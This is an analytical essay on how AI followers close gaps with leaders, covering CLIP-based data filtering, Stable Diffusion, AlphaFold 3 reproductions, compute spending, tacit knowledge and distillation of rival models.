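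Datasets filtered with CLIP also inherited some of its flaws. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues examined the same kind of filter on CommonPool, another web dataset, with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They found that the filter was more likely to discard material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the unfiltered data. OpenAI's documentation had said that any deployed use of CLIP was out of scope, yet image generators with tens of millions of users were trained on LAION's data.

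Public training data could also become unavailable. In December 2023, LAION took LAION-5B offline after a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Developers had already trained many models on the dataset, so its removal affected newcomers more than early users.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's selection

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) at Meta avoided using CLIP's weights. In *DEMYSTIFYING CLIP DATA*, they reconstructed OpenAI's method of selecting image-caption pairs, using the few sentences about it in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had searched for captions containing any of 500,000 words and phrases. The list included all words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles and the entries of WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Xu and colleagues had to guess two of the thresholds. They also lacked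 Wikipedia's search statistics, so they used 26 days of page views instead.

In Common Crawl they found 1.6 billion pairs whose captions contained at least one entry. The matches were extremely uneven. Some 114,000 entries never appeared, while 16,000 accounted for 94.5% of all matches. "Photo" alone appeared 54 million times. OpenAI had dealt with this by taking at most 20,000 pairs per entry, and Meta's version, MetaCLIP, does it by random sampling. If n_e captions contain entry e, the chance that this entry selects a given caption, and the chance that the caption stays in the dataset, are

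$$p_e=\min\left(1,\frac{20{,}000}{n_e}\right),\qquad P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_e(1-p_e)$$

where the product runs over all entries in the caption. A caption that says only "photo" has one chance in 2,700 of staying. "Photo of an axolotl" always stays if fewer than 20,000 captions mention axolotls. The procedure thus removes a great deal of repetitive material and keeps the rare subjects, without any neural network judging the pictures.

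Xu and colleagues then trained the same small network on different datasets for the same number of steps. It scored 54.1% on ImageNet with unselected web data and 57.4% with English data only. Keeping only captions that matched the list raised the score to 60.8%, and balancing the entries raised it to 65.5%. The network scored 63.4% with OpenAI's private data and 60.0% with LAION-400M, although OpenCLIP's documentation reports 62.9% for a network of this type, so some of LAION's disadvantage may come from training details.

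Other groups have since trained the L/14 network on additional datasets. A version of OpenCLIP's documentation hosted by Mintlify lists some of their results, and the table combines these with results from Cherti et al. and Xu et al.

| Training data for the L/14 network | How the pairs were chosen | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | OpenAI's CLIP as filter | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | OpenAI's CLIP as filter | 75.2% |
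| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | Word list with balancing | 75.5% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | Rebuilt word list with balancing | 76.2% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | Rebuilt word list with balancing | 79.2% |
| DataComp-1B | CLIP filter combined with other filters | 79.2% |
| DFN-2B | A network built specially for filtering | 81.4% |

The scores range over almost nine points, though the network is essentially the same in every row. The amount of training also varied, so differences in data can't explain the whole range. But the MetaCLIP models trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion pairs had the same amount of training, and their scores differ by three points.

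MetaCLIP appeared 31 months after the CLIP paper. Technical difficulty can explain little of that delay, because the web archive and a description of OpenAI's procedure had been public all along. LAION already had a workable substitute, and few other groups with enough computing power had a strong reason to find out why OpenAI's data was better. *Meta CLIP 2* later adapted the procedure to captions in all languages, and its H/14 model beat the English-only equivalent by 0.8 points on ImageNet.

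Withholding the dataset delayed others, but OpenAI had released the weights, which LAION needed to build a replacement dataset, and a paragraph on data selection, which Meta needed to build its own. If OpenAI had also withheld the weights and that paragraph, others would have had to develop their own filter. The later success of DFN suggests that this was possible, though it would probably have taken longer.

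### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI presented the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and initially let only selected people use it. In August 2022 Stability AI and its partners released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could run on a good home computer. Stable Diffusion's design came from work that academics in Munich and Heidelberg had published in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 was announced, so the four months between April and August are a misleading measure of how long it took to copy DALL-E 2.

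Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, wanted to reduce the computation needed to train and run diffusion models. Most of the information in a digital image describes detail too fine for people to notice, but a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it at every denoising step. The best models of this kind often took 150 to 1,000 days of computing time on a V100 chip to train. Generating 50,000 images took about five days on an A100 chip, or nearly nine seconds per image.

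They solved this by compressing the images first. They trained one network to shrink each side of a picture by a factor f and another to restore the picture afterwards. With f = 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, which has 64 times fewer positions. The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from the compressed picture instead of the pixels, guided by vectors that another network, the text encoder, produces from the caption. Developers can train the compression networks once and reuse them in many generators.

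In the 2021 paper, Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the rest of the model. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used the pretrained text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP L/14 and left its weights unchanged, according to Hugging Face's model card *stable diffusion v1 1*. The card credits the idea of a fixed, pretrained encoder to Imagen, a Google image generator from May 2022. Another Hugging Face card, *Stable Diffusion*, lists the first version's training data as the English part of LAION-5B, followed by 170 million of LAION's high-resolution images.

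Stable Diffusion therefore used OpenAI's work twice, in the text encoder and in the filter that selected the training data. It did not use DALL-E 2's method, in which one network predicts a CLIP image vector from the caption and a diffusion model turns that vector into a picture. OpenAI had released CLIP for research on classifying images more than a year before Stable Diffusion used it. Stable Diffusion 2 later replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one from OpenCLIP, as Wortsman notes.

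The training run took 150,000 A100-hours (6,250 chip-days), or a little over three weeks on 256 chips, and cost about $600,000. That was about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-3, so a small company could afford it. The run still used much more compute than the earlier pixel-based models. Compression reduced the compute needed for each step, but the developers trained on a much larger and more varied set of pictures, which used many times more compute than compression saved. Stable Diffusion 3 cost around $10 million.

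Stable Diffusion made similar uses possible, but its release doesn't establish that it was as good as DALL-E 2. There is better evidence for Imagen, which Google presented weeks after DALL-E 2. Schuhmann and colleagues report in *LAION-5B* that Imagen had an FID of 7.27 on MS-COCO, better than DALL-E 2's. Google had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, so even a company with enormous private datasets found the public one useful.

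### The gap in images and video in 2026

Closed image generators still led in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* shows users two pictures made from the same prompt, without naming the generators, and converts their votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had a rating of 1339. The best open-weight entry, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, had 1230. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of Δ points corresponds to winning a share P of the votes:

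$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

For a lead of 109 points, P is about 65%, so users would still prefer the open model's picture in about one comparison out of three. The leaderboard lists the open model as "agentic", which suggests that the system does more than generate one picture from the prompt. GPT Image 2 would beat the next open model, HiDream-O1-Image-Dev, about 71% of the time.

Another public ranking, Arena (2026), gave a similar result in January 2026, when OpenAI's best model led a Tencent model with downloadable weights by 88 points, equivalent to winning 62% of votes. The two sites' ratings aren't comparable, so they don't show whether the gap grew between January and June. OpenAI also released a stronger model in September, GPT Image 2.5, whose best version was 24 points ahead of GPT Image 2 on a later Artificial Analysis list that used a different scale.

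Votes on pairs of pictures measure what people like at a glance. They may miss differences that matter to a professional user, such as whether a generator can change one detail of a picture without changing the rest. They also don't separate the effect of the image model from that of the language model that may rewrite its prompt.

OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and described it as a diffusion transformer. Tencent released the weights of another diffusion transformer, HunyuanVideo, in December 2024, and Alibaba released those of a third, Wan 2.1, two months later. Outside developers could therefore build capable video generators with the shared architecture within a year, but release dates are weak evidence of quality. The gap in video may also differ from the gap in still images, because training on video takes much more data and compute.

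### AlphaFold 3 and its first copies

Protein models can be used to compare an openly described method with a secret one. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other proteins, DNA, RNA or small molecules such as drugs. The two companies published the method in detail in May 2024 but did not release the code until November. In the meantime, outsiders could use the model only through a website, which limited the number of predictions and barred commercial use.

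The model first compares each protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. A network called the Pairformer then builds a table of how every part of the complex relates to every other part. Finally, a diffusion model places the atoms to fit that table.

Four teams released reproductions of AlphaFold 3 within about six months of its paper: Baidu with HelixFold3, the start-up Chai Discovery with Chai-1, ByteDance with Protenix, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Boltz-1. The speed suggests that the published description was good enough to build from. Equalling its performance took much longer. In February 2026, 21 months after the paper, ByteDance reported that a new version, Protenix-v1, matched AlphaFold 3 with the same training data cutoff, model size and computing budget per prediction.

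Each of these conditions can determine which model scores higher. More recent training structures may include close relatives of the test cases. Allowing more attempts per prediction also helps, because a diffusion model produces a different structure each time it starts from new random positions, and the user can keep the one that the model rates highest. The OpenDDE Project's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) measures this effect for OpenDDE, a later open model from the company Aureka. On one set of antibodies and their targets, the same model's success rate rose from about 62% with one random start to about 73% with many.

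The OpenDDE Project also tested several of the earlier reproductions. It counted a prediction as successful if its DockQ score was above 0.23. DockQ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the predicted contact between two molecules agrees with the experimental one. On FoldBench, an existing benchmark, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 48.8% of antibody complexes and Protenix-v1 on 48.5%, which fits ByteDance's report of parity. The next table gives the results on a newer set of 164 antibody complexes.

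| Model | Year | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | 2024 | 16.7% |
| Boltz-1 | 2024 | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3, preview version | 2025 | 21.9% |
| Protenix-v1 | 2026 | 50.0% |
| ESMFold2 | 2026 | 51.0% |
| OpenDDE | 2026 | 66.4% |

With so few complexes, each rate could be off by about seven points in either direction, far too little to explain the difference between the 2024 and 2026 models. Antibodies are an especially hard test, and the early copies came closer to AlphaFold 3 on easier ones. Still, counting the late-2024 releases as full replications would shorten the estimated lag from 21 months to six.

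A large budget didn't guarantee a quick match either. OpenFold3, from a consortium of academics and companies, had cost about $17 million by the time of its preview in 2025, but the preview did less than half as well as Protenix-v1 on the new antibody complexes. The $17 million covers the whole project, not one training run, and the consortium gave away data and software.

### Copying a model without its method

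In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold 3 for drug discovery. This time the company published results but almost nothing about the method. It reported advances in predicting how drugs and other small molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins, how antibodies bind to their targets, where on a protein a drug could attach, and how strongly it would bind.

OpenDDE followed five months later, in July 2026, with public code and weights. Its developers write that it reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, but in the body of their paper they more cautiously describe it as narrowing the gap to IsoDDE in predicting antibody complexes, and refer to a "remaining gap". Their benchmark results don't list IsoDDE's scores beside OpenDDE's. They also had no access to IsoDDE's training recipe or prediction procedure, so they couldn't match its computing budget per prediction, as ByteDance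 had matched AlphaFold 3's.

OpenDDE also covers only part of what IsoDDE does. Its developers do not claim it is optimized for placing small molecules, screening drug candidates or ranking them by binding strength. They can support the claim that an open model came close to IsoDDE on antibodies and clearly passed AlphaFold 3, scoring 70.0% against 48.8% on FoldBench.

An incomplete match to a secret method took five months, compared with 21 months for parity with a published one, but the developers of OpenDDE had a much better starting point. They could build on AlphaFold 3's published method, the code of Protenix and OpenFold3, and two years of experience with such models. By their account, the main architectural difference from AlphaFold 3 is a Pairformer three times as wide, which takes about nine times as much computation. They also added a stage that refines the relations between smaller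 chemical units, and a loss that encourages touching surfaces to fit together. If Isomorphic Labs built IsoDDE on the same base, as seems likely, its secrecy protected only the latest improvements.

Scale seems to explain much of the rest of OpenDDE's progress. Its developers plotted six models and found that antibody accuracy rises smoothly with training compute, with diminishing returns. They slightly overcounted training tokens because they multiplied by 400 chips throughout, even though the final stage used 64. Correcting this lowers the count by about 13% and hardly affects the trend. However, the six models also differ in data and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of compute.

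Protein models are also unusually cheap to copy. OpenDDE has 655 million weights, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Training took 414,000 chip-hours, or around $800,000 at $2 an hour, and preparing the data took another 67,000 chip-hours. A medium-sized company can afford this, and many have a reason to, because a better prediction of how a drug binds could be worth a great deal. AlphaFold 3's ban on commercial use gave drug companies another reason to support an alternative.

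AlphaFold 3's training data were easier to get than CLIP's. Researchers have deposited experimental structures in the public Protein Data Bank for decades, so AlphaFold 3's followers could train on much the same structures as DeepMind. They supplemented these with structures predicted by earlier models. In OpenDDE's longest training stage, half the examples came from the Protein Data Bank, and most of the others were predictions, some of them from DeepMind's public database. As with CLIP, followers used the leader's earlier releases to assemble the training set for a later model.

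Neither protein case had a fixed test of whether the follower had caught up. ByteDance chose the benchmarks for its claim of parity, and OpenDDE's developers assembled the set of 164 complexes on which their model has its largest lead. They excluded experimental structures released after September 2021 from training, so the model is unlikely to have simply memorized the new complexes. But they also found little correlation between a model's accuracy on protein-protein contacts and its accuracy on small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules, so a follower could equal IsoDDE on antibodies and still be far behind in the work that matters most to Isomorphic Labs.

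## What does a follower still need when the architecture is public?

OpenDDE's developers, who built an open protein model, had a published design, public code, mostly public data, and computing needs that a medium-sized company could afford. A follower in language models faces a far larger computing bill, has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank for much of what it wants to teach its model, and must learn a good deal that papers leave out. Distillation, or training on the leader's outputs, may offer a shortcut.

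### The gap in compute

Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). The Chinese companies' figures come from documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. Anthropic's come from press reports about its own projections, so they are less certain.

| Company and period | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving users | Total at a yearly rate |
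|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months | $142 million | $38 million | about $240 million |
| Zhipu, first six months | $183 million | $9 million | about $380 million |

The last column assumes that MiniMax and Zhipu kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year. If so, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on computing as the two combined. For research and training alone, it spent about 11 times as much as Zhipu and 22 times as much as MiniMax. If the Chinese companies' spending rose during the year, the true ratios were somewhat lower. Dollars are also only a rough guide to computing power, because companies pay different prices for different chips.

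The leaders have since begun spending much more on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its estimated computing bill for all of 2025. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's was growing threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

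Chinese followers are also short of chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. Comparing two sites gives only a rough idea of how far China's domestic chips are from making up for the lack of American ones.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

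DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 left out the cost of earlier experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of such work in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They compared each company's spending on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models it released, allowing about three months between the spending and the release.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
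|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The other spending went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called such experiments essential before a long and costly run, because a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm.

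Going by these figures, a follower that knew exactly what had worked for OpenAI in 2024 could skip the exploration and do only the final runs, using about a tenth of the compute. In that ideal case, copying alone would make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

Real followers seem to be far from the ideal. Z.ai and MiniMax could read DeepSeek's account of V3 during much of the period, yet both spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that learns from others, but that share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. This figure somewhat understates the share for the other models, because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.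 They also measured money rather than operations, and chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

### Data, tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning has changed what counts as training data. A developer now needs environments, each with a task, a way for the model to act on it and a way to grade the result. For a mathematics question, the grader can compare the answer with a known solution. For a software repair, the environment has to include a working copy of the program, let the model change it and then run the tests.

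*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the key to reasoning is hard questions, a reliable grader and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation. R1's weaknesses fit that view. Software tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was only slightly better than V3 at it. R1 also couldn't use search engines or calculators, because DeepSeek had not yet built environments for training it to use them. For writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

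DeepSeek also trained two models to grade answers for general helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared, and the safety model learned from 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. A follower that copies R1's algorithm still has to build graders and the data to train them, or find a substitute, for every skill it cares about.

Programming is probably the easiest skill to catch up on. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to stay close in this area because public code is plentiful and programs are easy to check. In other areas, the leading American companies can buy more data and learn from far more users. Lambert is still surprised that these resources have given them such a small lead.

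### Know-how that papers leave out

Some of what a developer knows never gets written down. In the classic study of this problem, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether published physics and stolen drawings were enough to build a nuclear bomb. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, diagrams or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which they have not put into that form and perhaps cannot. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it.

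The version of the study in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories and on the history of each national program. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody who had worked on the original. The team repeated the American calculations and experiments and took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build it. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and who wrote a manual from memory, but it still took five years. It first planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the program had over 5,000 non-industrial staff. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design and then needed several years to make it work, and an American official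 commented that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

The Americans had also underestimated the work at the start. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff.

Missing know-how doesn't explain all of the delays. Nearly every program also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design would have taken if the material had already been available. By contrast, three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb made the step faster than the Americans had, so experience with a closely related project may help a lot. DeepSeek was in a similar position when it built R1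 just after V3.

Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program but will cause more early failures, higher costs and delay. That estimate seems sensible. Dennis also points out that equipment can replace know-how. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, laboratories bought a machine instead.

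### Training reports and AI assistants

In AI, too, software such as vLLM and Nvidia's Megatron now does work that once required rare engineers, and the best training reports record details that a team would otherwise have to discover for itself. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the randomness of the model's answers was lowered in the last stage of training because the text had become incoherent. It warns that too tight a limit on each update discards much of the training signal, while too loose a limit makes training unstable. It also reports that DeepSeek's smaller models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A follower that has read this can recognize the same problems in its own training runs.

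But the reports leave out most of the data and much of the code, and they seldom explain how a team made its choices. Lambert sees a general shortage of frontier-quality post-training recipes, especially for tasks that academic benchmarks don't cover. In an early case, Meta knew GPT-3's architecture but still produced a model, OPT-175B, that was very likely significantly weaker.

People carry the rest of the know-how from one company to another. Lambert describes Silicon Valley researchers chatting with friends after work about their models' technical secrets, while Chinese companies build openly on each other's innovations. Hiring can help a follower, but leaders also hire, and pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and perhaps $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI.

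Missing know-how probably delays AI developers less than it delayed weapons designers. A small training run may take only hours or days, and a team can watch the loss as it goes, whereas nuclear tests were rare and expensive. A follower with money can therefore learn from many mistakes quickly. Know-how that comes only from large runs is harder to get this way, because each lesson takes a great deal of compute.

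AI research assistants could further reduce the need for experience by writing training code or diagnosing failed runs, but it is hard to say by how much. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. But Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, and an assistant that falls short of that standard can still save a skilled engineer a lot of time.

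AI assistants may not narrow the gap between leaders and followers even if they work very well, because leaders can run more copies and use new models first. The assistants would help a follower most where it lacks knowledge the leader already has, and least where both are looking for something new.

### How distillation works

In its original form, distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. The loss for one position in a text is

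$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{v}p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" 0.7, "puppy" 0.2 and "cat" 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The loss is about 1.00. It falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A competitor usually sees only the teacher's text. If the teacher writes "dog", the student learns to make "dog" more likely, but the text doesn't show that "puppy" was the second choice. The student would need many answers to similar questions to learn that. Training on this text alone is a weaker method, but people now call it distillation too, and most of the current dispute is about it.

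The follower collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards bad answers and fine-tunes its own base model on the rest. DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher and published the results in *DeepSeek-R1*. It fine-tuned several open-weight models, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 examples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes this as distillation with full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text. The last row of the table gives an older OpenAI model for comparison.

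| Model | Active weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
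| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics by a wide margin but was well behind it in science and programming. Its 33.8% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A small model can evidently learn school mathematics much better than graduate-level science.

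Distillation also worked better than reinforcement learning for a mid-sized model. When DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled version.

The fine-tuning was cheap. At roughly 5,000 tokens per example, the 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one pass over them with 32 billion weights takes

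$$6\times(3.2\times10^{10})\times(4\times10^{9})\approx 7.7\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or less than a four-thousandth of the compute for pretraining V3. But that leaves out the cost of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained. A follower without a good base model of its own, or an open-weight one to start from, can't get these results for anything like that price.

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with compressed attention, while the students were ordinary dense transformers from Alibaba and Meta. The students received only text from R1, so keeping its architecture secret would not have prevented the distillation. A follower who can get enough of a leader's outputs has little need for the leader's architecture.

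### Style and ability

Early attempts at distilling a competitor's chatbot gave much worse results. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. At first the results looked excellent. Paid raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, judged about 70% of the imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

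On standard tests of knowledge and programming, however, the imitators did no better than the base models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but often got the facts wrong, and the raters had missed many of the errors. Training on more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

In another experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers like those in one test of factual knowledge. A model trained on these improved greatly on that test and scored close to ChatGPT. So imitation could transfer a narrow ability even in 2023, but a modest collection of assorted conversations was not enough to transfer everything ChatGPT had learned from the web.

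DeepSeek's later success is consistent with this. DeepSeek had stronger base models, nearly 30 times as many tokens, and answers that spelled out the reasoning and had mostly passed a check. It also concentrated on mathematics, science and code, which is closer to the narrow experiment than the broad one. The 2023 finding no longer holds for distillation in general, but it is still a good reason to distrust a distilled model that has only impressed users or done well on a few familiar benchmarks.

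### How much do companies distil from their rivals?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale and in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. According to Anthropic, the companies mainly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and tool use. It also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which would mean that distillation can supply a grader for training as well as examples to train on.

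These are one company's claims about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Anthropic also supports restricting chip exports to China, and argued that the alleged campaigns strengthened the case for doing so. Fortune (2026) presented the claims as allegations, in an article that also discussed where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when companies apply it to their own models.

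Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how much the three companies gained. If each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens, as an estimate in the Epoch AI essay assumes, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total would be more than 30 times the set DeepSeek used to distil R1, easily enough to matter in post-training. DeepSeek's would be less than half of that set, too little to explain much of what its models can do unless the exchanges were unusually valuable.

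The evidence from the models themselves is ambiguous. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but the web now contains so much AI-written text that a model could learn to do this by accident.

For a November 2026 investigation, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is attractive because a team can pay for one expensive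 answer and then use it many times.

The documents show that distillation is common in China, in both industry and universities, but most of the examples are small projects for particular skills, not attempts to copy a whole frontier model. People with inside knowledge disagree about its overall effect. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and the US government has begun to threaten sanctions over it. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

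### Can a follower make up for a tenfold gap?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, considers a company with a tenth of a leader's compute. The company might use its compute more efficiently by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or distilling the leader's models. Ho concludes that all three together probably don't make up for the gap.

The argument turns on the difference between the two companies. A method that saves both of them two thirds of their compute leaves the gap at ten. If r is the follower's efficiency gain divided by the leader's, then

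$$\text{remaining gap}=\frac{10}{r_{\text{invention}}\times r_{\text{copying}}\times r_{\text{distillation}}}$$

Ho doubts that invention favours the follower. A shortage of chips does push companies to be frugal, and DeepSeek's compressed attention is a good example. But leaders can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. He adds that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. That is weaker evidence, since those companies also had an early start and many more researchers. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were far more than ten times as efficient as others, so a follower could gain a large advantage. But if it published its methods, it would quickly lose that advantage, because the leaders could use them too. It seems fair to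 set r for invention at about 1.

Ho may be too sceptical about the benefits of copying. He cites economic research in which a 10% rise in R&D by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2% to 3%. But market value is a poor measure of how much compute a company saves by learning about a rival's method. He also points out that leaders copy followers, but a leader will already have tried many of a follower's ideas, so the follower probably learns more. His better argument is that a follower that learns of an improvement in pretraining must still do its own run, which takes perhaps three months, while the leader moves on. This applies less to post-training, which can be quicker. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about eight days. The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai suggests that copying has spared followers only part of the cost of experiments.

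Ho considers distillation the most promising of the three, with a gain of perhaps several-fold. On the MATH benchmark, models distilled from R1 matched undistilled models with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Ho therefore looked at wider sets of tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the originals, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

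A later result supports the several-fold estimate, under favourable conditions. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes small models distilled from Apertus-8B, an open model whose developers had full access to its probabilities. The student with 1.5 billion weights performed competitively and took 0.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, compared with 1.7 × 10²² and 5.6 × 10²² for two ordinary models of about the same size. Computing the teacher's probabilities took another 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which the developers could spread over several students. For this student alone, the total would have been 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, more than for one of the ordinary models and 2.5 times less than for the other. A competitor would also have to pay for the teacher's answers, and would get only their text, without the probabilities.

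Distillation also has limits that a compute ratio doesn't capture. A leader can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to chosen customers. Lambert thinks distillation explains much of how open models have kept up so far, but expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher's answers. DeepSeek's researchers called distillation economical and effective, but wrote that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

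Suppose that r is 1 for invention, 1.5 for copying and 4 for distillation, which are guesses loosely based on the evidence. Their product is 6, which leaves the follower with a gap of about 1.7. Modestly raising the guesses to 2 for copying and 5 for distillation closes the gap completely. Ho's "probably" is therefore about right, because small changes in the guesses reverse the answer.

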